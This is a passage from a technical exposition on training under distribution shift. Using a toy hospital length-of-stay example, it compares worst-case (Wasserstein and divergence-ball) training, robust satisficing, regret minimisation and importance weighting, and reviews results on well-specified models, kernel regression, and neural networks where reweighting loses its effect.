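Li and colleagues bound the excess loss on the actual target, whereas most earlier results concerned performance on the source or the worst case over the uncertainty set. They assume a bounded loss with a Lipschitz constant of at most $L$ and measure the shift by the Wasserstein distance $W_1(S,T)$.

The bound for ordinary training takes three steps. The target loss of a model $h$ is at most its source loss plus $L\,W_1(S,T)$. Ordinary training brings the source loss close to $J_S$, the lowest loss any model in the class can reach on the source. Subtracting $J_T$, the lowest reachable loss on the target, gives

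$$R_T(h)-J_T\ \le\ L\,W_1(S,T)+(J_S-J_T)+O(1/\sqrt n)$$

The last term is the sampling error. Li and colleagues give an example in which the bound is exact, so the dependence on the size of the shift cannot be improved in general.

For worst-case training over a Wasserstein ball $\mathcal U_r$ with radius $r$, they prove

$$R_T(h)-J_T\ \le\ L\min_{Q\in\mathcal U_r}W_1(Q,T)+\Big[\max_{Q\in\mathcal U_r}R_Q(h_S)-R_S(h_S)\Big]+(J_S-J_T)+O(1/\sqrt n)$$

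where $h_S$ is the best model for the source. The first term contains only the part of the distance that the ball does not cover. It falls as the radius grows and reaches zero once the ball contains the target. The term in square brackets is a penalty for robustness, which rises with the radius.

The hospital shows both movements. Suppose stays can only be 2 or 6 days. Turning 20% of patients from 2-day into 6-day cases moves them by 0.8 days on average, so a ball of radius 0.8 contains every share of older patients from 0 to 40%. For predictions between 2 and 6, $L$ is 4. If the target has 40% older patients and the sample is unlimited, the terms are:

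| Radius | Shares in the set | Uncovered distance × $L$ | Penalty | Bound on excess loss | Actual excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 3.20 | 0 | 1.92 | 0.64 |
| 0.4 | 10–30% | 1.60 | 0.96 | 1.28 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 | 0–40% | 0 | 1.92 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0–50% | 0 | 2.88 | 1.60 | 0.16 |

The bound is the sum of the two terms and $J_S-J_T$, which is −1.28 here. It is loose, but it is lowest at the right radius, which equals the size of the shift.

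For a target with 10% older patients, however, the bound is a poor guide to the actual excess loss. As the radius grows from 0 to 0.4, the bound falls from 2.72 to 2.08 while the excess loss rises from 0.16 to 0.64. Enlarging the ball brings the target inside it but also moves the prediction up when it should go down. An upper bound that depends on the distance to the target cannot account for this change in the wrong direction.

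### Naming an acceptable loss instead of a radius

Robust satisficing, which Li and colleagues credit to Long and colleagues (2023), asks the developer for a loss $\tau$ that they would accept on the source. It then finds the model with the smallest $k$ for which

$$R_Q(h)\le \tau+k\,W_1(Q,S)\quad\text{for every distribution }Q$$

The loss on another distribution can exceed $\tau$ by at most an amount proportional to that distribution's distance from the source. In the hospital example, accepting a source loss of 3.20 gives a prediction of 3.6 and $k=0.8$, so each increase of 10 percentage points in the share of older patients adds at most 0.32 to the loss. Ordinary training has a lower source loss of 2.56, but its loss rises by 0.96 for the same increase. In the corresponding bound, $k$ replaces $L$ and the tolerance $\tau-J_S$ replaces the penalty.

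The prediction of 3.6 is also the worst-case solution for a radius of 0.8. Kurtz and van Parys (2026), in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, show more generally that, under fairly mild convexity conditions, some satisficing solution is also a worst-case solution at some radius. Satisficing therefore does not remove the choice of radius, though a hospital manager may find it easier to say "I can accept a 25% higher loss here" than to name a Wasserstein distance.

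Li and colleagues compare the two methods by giving both the same partial information about the shift. Suppose first that the developer knows the size of the shift but not its direction. Worst-case training uses the size as its radius. Satisficing sets $\tau$ to the highest loss that the ordinary model could have at that distance, which is 4.48 for the hospital if the shift is 20 points. This tolerance is so high that any prediction between about 3.9 and 4.1 meets it for every age mix. Worst-case training predicts 3.6, which is closer to the best prediction whether the share falls to zero or rises to 40%.

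The theory also favours worst-case training here, because the two penalties are about equal and its distance term is zero. Li and colleagues used each method to choose stock levels for two products in simulations with 500 random shift directions. Worst-case training had lower losses than satisficing overall, and satisficing did worse than ordinary training. Worst-case training did not beat ordinary training in every direction. It stocked more of the product whose shortages cost more, which helped only when demand for that product rose.

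Now suppose the developer knows the direction of the shift but has to guess its size. They expect more older patients and guess a share of 30%, but the true share is 40%. Worst-case training returns 3.2, with an excess loss of 0.16. Satisficing sets $\tau$ to the ordinary model's loss at the guessed target, 3.52, and returns about 3.8, with an excess loss of 0.03. It does better because setting $\tau$ this way hedges against a larger shift, as if the share could reach 44%. If the developer had correctly guessed 40%, worst-case training would have had no excess loss and satisficing about 0.16.

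Li and colleagues prove that satisficing has the better bound when the guess is far enough below the truth. When the guess is right or too high, their theory does not settle the comparison. In their simulation of ten shops that order stock before demand rises, satisficing cost less than worst-case training when the guess was much too small. When the guess was too large and early stock was cheap, worst-case training ordered far too much and cost more than both other methods. As early stock became more expensive, the ranking of the two robust methods reversed. Li and colleagues concede that a decision maker may not have the partial information these comparisons assume.

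### Populations that are hard for any model

The worst-case distribution may be one on which every model does badly. In the hospital example, the lowest achievable loss is 0 if no patients are older and 3.84 if 40% are, so the 40% case determines the worst-case solution. Much of the loss in that case is unavoidable, and training for it increases the avoidable loss on other distributions.

Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, give an example with two populations. In the first, the outcome is always 0.1. In the second, it is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The same prediction, either 0.3 or 0.6, must be used for both, and the loss is squared error. Predicting 0.3 gives expected losses of 0.04 in the first population and 0.29 in the second, while predicting 0.6 gives 0.25 and 0.26. Worst-case training picks 0.6 because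 its larger loss, 0.26, is below 0.29. But 0.25 of the loss in the second population is noise that no prediction can remove. Choosing 0.6 over 0.3 lowers the loss there by only 0.03 and raises it in the first population by 0.21.

Their remedy is to subtract what was unavoidable before taking the maximum:

$$\min_h\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal U}\ \Big[R_Q(h)-\min_{h'}R_Q(h')\Big]$$

The quantity in brackets is the excess loss on $Q$, known as regret in this literature. For hospitals with 0 to 40% older patients, the best predictions run from 2 to 3.6. The midpoint, 2.8, has the smallest maximum regret, 0.64. Minimising the worst-case loss instead gives a prediction of 3.6, whose regret reaches 2.56 at a hospital without older patients. However, the worst-case loss is 4.48 for a prediction of 2.8, compared with 3.84 for 3.6. *Distributionally Robust Regret Optimal Control Under Moment-Based Ambiguity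 Sets* (2025) reports the same trade-off in control problems, where minimising regret can give more balanced performance but a higher worst-case loss.

Here the regret solution equals the ordinary one only because 20% is the middle of the range. For a range of 0 to 60%, minimising worst-case regret gives 3.2 and minimising worst-case loss gives 4. With Wasserstein balls based on squared distance, however, Fiechtner and Blanchet (2025) prove in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* that for strictly convex quadratic losses the ordinary solution minimises the worst-case regret at every radius.

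A newsvendor who buys papers at 0.1 and sells them at 2 illustrates the conservatism of worst-case loss. Expected demand is 100 with a standard deviation of 10. The newsvendor orders about 117 papers under ordinary training and only about 112 under worst-case training, although an unsold paper costs very little. The larger order earns more under most of the normal demand distributions in the ball, and its advantage there is much larger than its disadvantage under the others.

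Kurtz and van Parys object that minimising regret can leave a developer less protected than ordinary training does. Suppose the possible shares in the hospital run from 0 to 30%. Minimising regret then gives 2.6, while ordinary training gives 2.8, and at a hospital with 30% older patients the loss is 3.72 instead of 3.52. In their example, which places a service hub to minimise customers' squared distances, the regret solution had a higher worst-case cost than the ordinary one at every radius. Fiechtner and Blanchet reply that the right direction depends on what the developer stands to gain and lose. If newspapers are cheap and profitable, more uncertainty can be a good reason to order more.

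Minimising worst-case regret can also select the poorer model when no model does well everywhere, as Agarwal and Zhang show. Suppose one model has losses of 0.5 and 0.9 in two populations, a second has 0.51 and 0.4, and a third has 0 and 1. Because the third model has zero loss in the first population, the first two have regrets of 0.5 and 0.51 there. Minimising worst-case regret therefore selects the first model, although its loss in the second population is 0.9, compared with 0.4 for the second model. Minimising worst-case loss selects the second model, which Agarwal and Zhang call arguably the right choice.

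The better criterion depends on what the developer is accountable for. A developer who must budget for the highest total cost has reason to minimise worst-case loss, while one whose model will be compared with a model built for the new hospital has reason to minimise regret.

Worst-case regret is often harder to compute than worst-case loss. Agarwal and Zhang's algorithm works with a finite list of candidate targets and needs the best model for each one as a benchmark. For some piecewise-linear losses, Fiechtner and Blanchet prove that even evaluating a model's worst-case regret over a Wasserstein ball is NP-hard, although its worst-case loss is easy to compute.

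Minimising worst-case loss does not always lead to poor regret. Nietert and Kuhn (2026), in *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression*, study linear models with one or more outputs. When there are few outputs, worst-case training comes within a constant factor of the best possible regret. With many inputs and outputs, its regret can exceed the best possible by a factor that grows with their number, while minimising worst-case regret avoids this growth. Ordinary training can have arbitrarily large regret in this setting, although it is safe when the shift is small compared with the variation in the inputs.

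### What can stand in for target data

Both criteria need a set of possible targets. Kurtz and van Parys avoid committing to one radius. For each radius, they take the gap between a model's worst-case loss and the lowest worst-case loss any model could have at that radius, and they choose the model that minimises the largest gap across all radii. If the upper limit on the hospital's share of older patients might be anywhere from 20% to 50%, the answer is 3.4, and the gap is at most 0.36 whichever limit is right. With no limit on the share, the answer is about 3.8 and the largest gap is 0.95. This works because the hospital's losses are bounded. If outcomes have no upper limit, it may be impossible to keep the gap below a constant, and the developer has to decide how fast the permitted gap should grow with the radius.

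Without target data, the developer can use a record of earlier shifts between sites or years to choose the radius. Suppose the developer knows the share of older patients in nine other hospitals, and the highest is 38%. If the next hospital comes from the same process as those nine, each of the ten is equally likely to have the highest share. The new hospital therefore has a one in ten chance of exceeding 38%, so an uncertainty set that reaches 38% protects against a rise with 90% probability. For 95%, the developer needs nineteen hospitals. More patients from the same nine hospitals would measure their shares more precisely but would add no new shifts.

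The premise is that future shifts resemble past ones. It fails if the developer's first customers were similar hospitals and the next one is in another country, or if the age mix drifts in one direction over the years. The developer can't check it from the nine hospitals alone.

Forecasters can learn from a new error every period. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) sets the radius near a high quantile of past forecast errors under similar conditions, then tunes it to improve the resulting decisions. But errors on single outcomes include ordinary noise. In the hospital example, a prediction of 2.8 days is off by 0.8 or 3.2 days for every stay even when nothing has shifted, so a radius based on these errors can be much larger than a change in the age mix requires.

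*Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) starts with a radius based on historical data and uses past outcomes to adjust it over time towards 90% coverage. The paper calls this "an empirical tuning rule". The adjustment needs a continuing supply of outcomes after the model goes into use, which a developer preparing a single release does not have.

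Records can also suggest which directions to guard against. *Experimental Site Selection under Directional Distribution Shifts* (2025) considers only shifts in which sites may be over- or under-represented along directions the analyst considers possible. If the hospital's developer rules out a fall in the share of older patients, leaving a range of 20% to 40%, the worst-case solution stays at 3.6 because the 40% hospital still determines it. The regret solution moves from 2.8 to 3.2, and its largest excess loss drops from 0.64 to 0.16. If the share then falls to 10%, the new regret solution's excess loss is 0.64.

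## When both methods give the same model as ordinary training

In the toy hospital, the two corrections matter only because the model predicts a single number for everybody. If it predicts $a_Y$ days for younger patients and $a_O$ days for older ones instead, the source loss with weights $w_Y$ and $w_O$ is

$$0.8\,w_Y\,(a_Y-2)^2+0.2\,w_O\,(a_O-6)^2$$

Each prediction appears in its own term of the loss, so the loss is smallest when the predictions are 2 and 6, whatever the positive weights. Importance weighting therefore gives the same model as ordinary training. Worst-case training does too, because each term is already at its minimum.

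Noise in the lengths of stay complicates this only for worst-case training, because an adversary in a divergence ball can reweight patients by how long they happened to stay. Suppose three quarters of younger patients stay 1 day and a quarter stay 5, which keeps their mean at 2. If the ambiguity set contains every subpopulation of at least half the source, the adversary doubles the weight of the 5-day cases, and worst-case training predicts 2.6 for younger patients, although 2 remains the better prediction whatever the age mix.

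### Well-specified models

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove a general version of the hospital result for models with a fixed number of parameters. They study maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed outputs most probable. This is ordinary training with a particular loss, and with normally distributed noise it is the same as least squares. If the model is well-specified and only the inputs shift, its excess loss on the target is, apart from constant and logarithmic factors, at most

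$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}\left(\mathcal I_T\,\mathcal I_S^{-1}\right)}{n}$$

Here $\mathcal I_S$ and $\mathcal I_T$ are the Fisher information matrices of the source and the target, which measure how steeply the expected loss rises as the parameters move away from their true values. The inverse of $\mathcal I_S$ describes how uncertain the parameters remain after training, and $\mathcal I_T$ describes how much an error in each parameter raises the target loss. The trace ($\mathrm{Tr}$) of $\mathcal I_S^{-1}\mathcal I_T$, which is the sum of its diagonal entries, measures the total increase in target loss from this uncertainty.

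For the hospital model with two predictions, the trace is the sum over age groups of the target share divided by the source share. If 40% of target patients are older, the trace is 0.6/0.8 + 0.4/0.2 = 2.75, compared with 2 if the age mix doesn't shift. The two terms are the importance weights, 0.75 and 2, which determine how hard the problem is even though ordinary training never uses them.

Ge and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, which shows that no algorithm can beat this rate by more than a constant factor across all possible true parameters. In this sense ordinary training is minimax optimal. The bound holds with the source and target distributions fixed, so it applies even to a developer who knows every importance weight exactly. Shimodaira had shown only that, for large samples, equal weights are best among weighted versions of maximum likelihood.

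Weighting can make the estimate much less accurate here. In the earlier example of 20 independent features, each with its mean shifted by half a standard deviation, suppose the output is a linear function of the features plus noise. Ge and colleagues' formula for linear regression gives a trace of 25, compared with 20 without a shift, so ordinary training on 10,000 source examples is about as good as training on 8,000 labelled target examples. With full importance weighting, the corresponding large-sample formula gives a trace of about 3,300, so the same 10,000 source examples are only about as useful as 60 labelled target examples.

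The result requires the source data to determine every parameter the target depends on, which rules out a separate parameter for a group missing from the source, such as children. The weights don't need an upper limit.

It also needs enough data. For linear regression with $d$ features, the required sample size grows like $d$ when the mean shift is small and like $d^3$ when it is very large. *Optimal Algorithms in Linear Regression under Covariate Shift* (2025) also studies linear regression, in the high-dimensional case, and finds that accelerated stochastic gradient descent, a standard training algorithm with a kind of momentum, can be close to optimal even for fairly large shifts.

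The recommendation reverses when the model is misspecified. In the one-number hospital, for example, more source data never moves ordinary training away from 2.8. Ge and colleagues prove that the excess loss of weighted maximum likelihood still shrinks like $1/n$ under misspecification if the weights are bounded. Their optimality result for weighting is weaker than the one for ordinary training because it holds only for a source, target and model class that they constructed.

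### Flexible models and the strength of the penalty

Kernel ridge regression has no fixed list of parameters and can fit more detailed functions as the data grow. It minimises squared error plus a penalty on functions that vary sharply. *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression* (Ma, Pathak and Wainwright, 2022) shows that the unweighted version is minimax optimal up to a logarithmic factor when the penalty is set to suit $B$, an upper bound on the importance weights. This result assumes that the true function belongs to the model class.

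The best penalty shrinks as $B$, the upper bound on the weights, grows. A penalty makes the fitted function smoother, and it has the most influence where there are few source examples, which may be where most target inputs lie. For one common kind of kernel, the best penalty is proportional to $B^{-1/3}$, so it is half the usual size when the weights can be as large as 8. The error then behaves as if the source had one eighth as many examples.

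Under covariate shift, ordinary training can be optimal with a roughness penalty but not with a fixed limit on roughness, although the two versions are equally good without a shift. The version with the limit minimises the unweighted training loss over functions whose roughness stays below it. Ma and colleagues construct a covariate shift under which this version has an error of at least order $B^3/n^2$, even when the limit equals the roughness of the true function. If $B$ grows like $n^{2/3}$, that error never shrinks, while the error of the penalised version still goes to zero.

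If the weights have no upper limit but have a finite mean square $V^2$, Ma and colleagues use weights capped at $\sqrt{nV^2}$ and prove that this method is close to optimal. They show that their argument for the unweighted method no longer works in this case, but they don't prove that the method fails.

Without target data, the developer has to choose $B$ by guessing how far the target could be from the source. $B$ has the same meaning as the cap of $1/\alpha$ on the adversary's weights in worst-case training over subpopulations. With a flexible model, the developer doesn't need the weights but still has to guess $B$.

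Flexible models can also be misspecified, for example when the true function has jumps but the model class contains only smooth functions. In *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) analyse kernel ridge regression with arbitrary weights. They prove that as the sample grows, the fitted function converges to the best approximation of the truth under whatever input distribution the weights represent. If the truth is in the class, the fitted function converges to it whatever the weights. If it isn't, equal weights give the best approximation for the source, and only the correct importance weights give the best one for the target.

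Suppose the length of stay jumps from 2 to 6 days at age 65, and the model is a cubic curve in age. The curve must be wrong somewhere near 65, and the weights determine which ages get the larger errors. Adding terms to the polynomial would shrink those errors and reduce the benefit of weighting. Gogolashvili and colleagues describe very flexible models as close to the well-specified case but do not treat the two as the same. They call for more work on misspecified flexible models.

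### Networks that fit every training example

Large neural networks can often fit all their training data, and the weights may then lose their influence for a reason unrelated to whether the model is correct.

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 small photographs of each. They weighted the two classes in 17 different ways, from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs, and trained for 1,000 passes through the data. Early on, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. The effect then faded, and most weightings eventually gave results indistinguishable from those with no weighting. Accuracy was between 80% and 85% throughout.

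The fading persisted in several variations:

- When Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels, so that the two classes genuinely overlapped, the weights still had little effect, because the network could fit the wrong labels too.
- BERT, a language model that they trained to recognise paraphrases, also lost the effect, but only after more than 100 passes through the data. Developers usually train it for three or four.
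- Removing examples of one class, instead of lowering their weight, did change the predictions, and weighting the loss didn't undo that change.

They also compared the predictions image by image. For each importance weighting, they took a majority vote over nine networks, and the votes for different weightings agreed on 82% of test images. Networks that differed only in their random starting point agreed on 78%. This suggests that the weighting matters less than the starting point, but the comparison somewhat favors that conclusion because majority voting removes much of the random variation.

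A classifier with two training points shows the mechanism. Put a negative example at $-1$ and a positive one at $+1$, and classify by the sign of $sx+b$. With the exponential loss and a weight of $w$ on the positive example, the total loss is

$$w\,e^{-(s+b)}+e^{-(s-b)}$$

For any $s$, the best $b$ is $\tfrac12\log w$, which puts the boundary between the classes at $-\log w/(2s)$. The loss keeps falling as $s$ grows, so training keeps increasing $s$, and the boundary moves back toward 0, where it would be without weights. This happens even with a weight of 256, because the weight only adds a constant to $b$.

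The boundary drifts slowly. With a learning rate of 0.1, it is at about $-0.34$ after 1,000 steps and still at $-0.19$ after a million. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, prove the general result for linear classifiers. If some line separates the classes, gradient descent converges to the separating line with the largest margin, whatever the weights, and the remaining difference shrinks like one over the logarithm of the number of steps. The weights still affect the speed of convergence, and giving more weight to examples close to the boundary can increase it. If no line separates the classes, the weights permanently affect how the model fits the part of the data that a line can't separate.

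Worst-case training changes its weights at every step, so a result for fixed weights doesn't cover it. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, let the weights vary during training. Their analysis therefore covers most forms of worst-case training, including group DRO, which minimises the loss of the worst group. One example illustrates their argument for linear models with squared loss. Suppose the only training example has input (1, 2) and output 5, and both parameters start at zero. Parameters (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2) all predict 5 correctly. But every gradient step is a multiple of the input, and the weights change only its length, so training stays on the line through (0, 0) and (1, 2). The only correct setting on that line is (1, 2).

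With more examples, the line becomes a higher-dimensional space. If there are more parameters than examples, this space still normally contains exactly one setting that fits every example. Zhai and colleagues checked this with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Ordinary training, importance weighting and group DRO all converged to the same parameters. The researchers also extend the proof to very wide networks, which behave almost like linear models during training. They concede that ordinary networks may not behave this way, and that the result requires training for a very long time.

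### What regularisation and early stopping restore

The weights' loss of influence depends on the training loss going to zero, so anything that keeps the training loss higher can make the weights matter again. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, an L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, restored some of the effect. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, didn't, probably because it leaves the parameters free to grow. Byrd and Lipton were uncomfortable with using an L2 penalty this way, because the influence of the weights then depends on the penalty's strength, which has no obvious connection to the shift. Zhai and colleagues add that the penalty has to be strong enough to raise the training loss noticeably. If the loss still falls below some small $\epsilon$, the predictions of a very wide network trained with weights differ from those of an ordinary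 one by at most about $\sqrt{\epsilon}$.

Sagawa and colleagues measured how much this matters for group DRO. Besides Waterbirds, they used CelebA and MultiNLI. CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs in which the task is to recognise blond hair, and its smallest group is blond men. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences in which one may contradict the other. The table gives test accuracy on the worst group, with ordinary training before the slash and group DRO after it.

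| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings, to convergence | 60.0% / 76.9% | 41.1% / 41.1% | 65.7% / 66.4% |
| Strong L2 penalty | 21.3% / 84.6% | 37.8% / 86.7% | no gain from the penalty |
| Early stopping | 6.7% / 86.0% | 25.0% / 88.3% | 66.0% / 77.7% |

With standard settings, ordinary training and group DRO both fitted at least 99% of the training examples in every group, and group DRO had almost no advantage in worst-group accuracy except on Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues describe the two methods as performing similarly there too, which seems inconsistent with a gap of 17 points. With early stopping, group DRO had much higher worst-group accuracy on all three datasets. Its average accuracy was lower than that of ordinary training to convergence, by 4.1 points on Waterbirds, 3.0 on CelebA and 1.1 on MultiNLI.

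Regularisation without group DRO reduced performance on the worst group in both image datasets. When a network can't fit every example, ordinary training puts the errors in the smallest groups, because errors there raise the average loss least. As in the one-number hospital example, once the model has to compromise, the weights determine which groups it fits better.

These experiments are from 2019 to 2022, and the basic finding has held up since. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small replication on the same photographs, found that the effect of weighting faded again and that weighting works better with more regularisation. More recent work has mainly explained why the timing matters and identified cases where weights keep their effect.

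In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with only 10. Under ordinary training, the network separated the two common digits by step 40, the common digits from the rare ones by step 150, and the two rare digits only at step 183. With weights, it had made balanced progress on all these distinctions by step 70. In their simplified model of a network, the time needed to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to how strongly the training labels express it. When common classes have ten times as many examples as rare ones, ordinary training takes about $\sqrt{10}\approx3.2$ times as long to learn the distinction between rare classes as the one between common classes. Weights proportional to one over the square root of the class frequency make the two times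 equal. Training reaches the same end point with or without weights, so weighting helps only if the developer stops before then.

Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, look at a common shortcut: keeping a large trained network fixed and retraining only its last layer on a modest dataset. The last layer has few enough parameters that it often can't fit every example, so weights do work. The usual choice, however, is too small. Suppose a fraction $\pi$ of examples belongs to the rare class and there are $\delta$ parameters per example. For two bell-shaped classes and squared loss, the weight on the rare class that makes the two error rates equal is

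$$\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}+\left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}-1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi-\delta}$$

The first term is the ratio of class frequencies, which is the importance weight for a target where both classes are equally common. With 20% rare examples and one parameter for every five examples, that ratio is 4, but the best weight is 4 + 3 = 7. Once $\delta$ exceeds $2\pi$, no weight makes the errors equal. In tests on CelebA photographs, the best weight likewise rose as the number of retraining examples fell. The theory also favours weighting over discarding common examples, which Byrd and Lipton had suggested for networks that fit every training example.

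Changing the loss function is another way to keep the weights effective. Zhai and colleagues point to a 2022 proposal to replace the exponential tail of the usual classification losses with a polynomial one. In the two-point example, take a loss of one over the margin, which makes the total loss $w/(s+b)+1/(s-b)$. Under gradient descent, $b$ then grows in proportion to $s$, and with a weight of 256 the boundary settles at about $-0.73$ and stays there with further training. Zhai and colleagues also recommend larger training sets and using pretraining to get a better starting point, because in their theory the final model depends on the examples and the starting point but not on the weights.

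### Worst-case training of classifiers

In classification, worst-case training can give the same model as ordinary training even when the model doesn't fit all the data. Developers usually care about the error rate, which is the average of the 0-1 loss, where a wrong label counts as 1 and a right one as 0. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, prove that when the ambiguity set is an f-divergence ball, the worst-case 0-1 loss ranks classifiers in the same order as their error rate on the source, as long as the worst-case loss is below 1.

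This happens because the adversary can distinguish only errors from correct answers. Its best move is to raise the weight of all errors equally, so the worst-case loss depends only on the source error rate $e$, and it rises with $e$ until it reaches 1. In a chi-square ball of radius 0.5, for instance, the worst-case loss is $e+\sqrt{e(1-e)}$, which is 27% for an error rate of 5% and 40% for an error rate of 10%.

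Suppose one classifier misclassifies a quarter of older patients and no younger ones, while another misclassifies 10% of both groups. If 20% of source patients are older, the classifiers' error rates are 5% and 10%, so the worst-case criterion favours the first for any such ball. At a hospital where 60% of patients are older, the error rates are 15% and 10%, so the second is better. The criterion does not account for this reversal because it lets errors become more common regardless of which patients they occur in.

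The criterion ranks all classifiers with a worst-case loss of 1 equally. With a minimum share of 5%, these include every classifier that is wrong at least 5% of the time.

Developers can't train on the 0-1 loss directly, because it is flat almost everywhere, so they use a smooth substitute such as cross-entropy. Hu and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and a fully flexible model, worst-case training on the usual substitutes still leads to the best classifier for the source. With a limited binary classifier, any solution of worst-case training is also a solution of ordinary training with a steeper loss, one that reacts more strongly to badly misclassified examples. This makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers and, in general, doesn't protect its error rate against shift. Regression is different because the training loss is usually also the loss that matters, as it is in the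 toy hospital.

Their remedy is to restrict the adversary. The developer sorts the source into categories, such as age groups, disease subtypes or places of collection, and the adversary may change how common each category is but not what is in it. For a moderate chi-square radius $\rho$, the worst-case error rate becomes

$$e+\sqrt{2\rho}\times\text{(standard deviation of the error rate across categories)}$$

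With the two age groups as categories and a radius of 0.5, this gives 5% + 10% = 15% for the first classifier and 10% for the second, which ranks them correctly for a hospital with 60% older patients. Group DRO is the case with no limit on the radius.

Hu and colleagues made twelve comparisons of the methods, using linear classifiers on eight datasets. Worst-case training over the unrestricted ball had a higher ordinary error rate than ordinary training in all twelve, so by their theorem it was also no better by its own worst-case criterion. The restricted version had a lower worst-case error across categories than ordinary training in eleven comparisons and tied in the other. On the Adult dataset, for instance, that error fell from 30.4% to 19.1%, while the ordinary error rate rose from 15.3% to 18.7%. The ordinary error rate sometimes rose much more, as in a letter-recognition task where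 it went from 17.5% to 34.2%. The restricted method minimises the same worst-case error that the test measures, so the results show that the training works, but not that real shifts follow the developer's categories.

### Do large models make shift harmless?

Ge and colleagues argue that their result is increasingly relevant because large models are so expressive that they are "approximately" well-specified, but they don't test this. The stronger conclusion that distribution shift doesn't matter for large models depends on several premises that fail in different ways.

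One assumption behind this argument is that a large model can represent the true relation between inputs and labels. The usual evidence is that such models can fit any training set, but Byrd and Lipton's network also fitted labels they had deliberately flipped. Fitting the training examples is little evidence that a model predicts correctly between them, where the target's inputs may lie.

The argument also assumes that the theorem for well-specified models covers large networks, which it usually does not. The theorem requires a single best setting of the parameters and many more examples than parameters. A large network usually has more parameters than examples, and it has many equally good settings because swapping two hidden units doesn't change its predictions. The size that makes the first assumption plausible therefore also violates the theorem's conditions. Ma and colleagues' result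 does cover very flexible models, but it requires a penalty that suits the largest importance weight.

The shift still raises the excess loss even where ordinary training is optimal. In the hospital with 1% older patients in the source and 50% in the target, the trace for the two-prediction model is 50.5, compared with 2 without a shift, so the excess loss is about 25 times as high. No algorithm can avoid most of this increase with the same records.

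The argument also assumes that only the inputs change. If older patients at the new hospital stay 8 days instead of 6, a larger model trained on the same records will be just as wrong about them as a small one. Unrecorded inputs can have the same effect, as in the reoffending example.

Sagawa and colleagues' results on CelebA are the clearest evidence that a correction can still be needed when weights make no difference at convergence. Ordinary training fitted nearly every training photograph but classified only 41.1% of blond men correctly. The same kind of network, trained on the same photographs with group DRO and early stopping, got at least 88.3% right in every group. Since a much better model was available, the weights' lack of effect at convergence was a sign that the correction had stopped working.

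For smaller models, a developer with target inputs can test whether the model is well-specified by training it with and without weights. Gogolashvili and colleagues' theorem implies that if it is, the two fits should converge to the same predictions. In the one-number hospital with 1,000 patients, weighted training gives about 2.8 and unweighted training about 3.6, with random errors of less than 0.1, so the model is clearly misspecified and the weights are worth using. If the weights are very uneven, the weighted fit may be too noisy for the comparison to show anything. The comparison also doesn't help for a network that fits every training example, because the two fits tend to agree whether or not they are right.

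## Partial knowledge of the target

Developers often know something about the target without having a sample from it. The new hospital's manager might say that between 10% and 30% of patients are older. Worst-case training can use this by dropping hospitals outside that range from the ambiguity set. With shares of older patients from 0 to 40%, the prediction was 3.6 and the excess loss was up to 2.56. With shares from 10% to 30%, the hardest hospital has 30% older patients, the prediction is 3.2, and the excess loss is at most 0.64.

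| Possible shares of older patients | Worst-case prediction | Largest possible excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0–40% | 3.6 | 2.56 |
| 10–30% | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| 15–25% | 3.0 | 0.16 |
| Exactly 20% | 2.8 | 0 |

Halving the range of possible shares cuts the largest excess loss to a quarter. When the range shrinks to a single share, the set contains one hospital, and worst-case training becomes importance weighting toward that hospital. The two methods are therefore opposite extremes, and the developer's uncertainty about the target determines where training falls between them.

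A wrong range can do harm. If 50% of patients turn out to be older, the prediction of 3.2 has an excess loss of 0.64, compared with 0.16 for 3.6. Even a correct range may not improve on ordinary training. For shares from 10% to 30%, ordinary training's prediction of 2.8 has an excess loss of at most 0.16, because the source's share of 20% is in the middle of that range.

### Known facts and the closest distribution

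A few published facts rarely identify the target, as with the hospital where half the patients are older and half live alone. Sutter and colleagues fill the gap with the principle of minimum discriminating information, which goes back to Solomon Kullback. Among all distributions that satisfy the known facts, it selects the one closest to the source in Kullback–Leibler divergence. Writing the facts as averages of a list of features $\psi(x,y)$, the solution gives each source example the weight

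$$w(x,y)=\frac{e^{z\cdot\psi(x,y)}}{\mathbb{E}_S[e^{z\cdot\psi(x,y)}]}$$

with the numbers $z$ chosen so that the weighted source data satisfy the facts. These weights play the same role as importance weights, but they come from summary facts instead of a target sample.

Suppose 10% of source patients are older and live alone, 10% are older and live with others, 10% are younger and live alone, and 70% are younger and live with others. The closest distribution in which half are older and half live alone has about 36% of patients in the first group, 14% in each of the next two, and 36% in the last. The weights are about 3.6, 1.4, 1.4 and 0.5. The method keeps the source's association between age and living alone because it can match the known proportions without changing it. If most older people in the new hospital's town live with their families, that association doesn't hold there and the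 weights are wrong.

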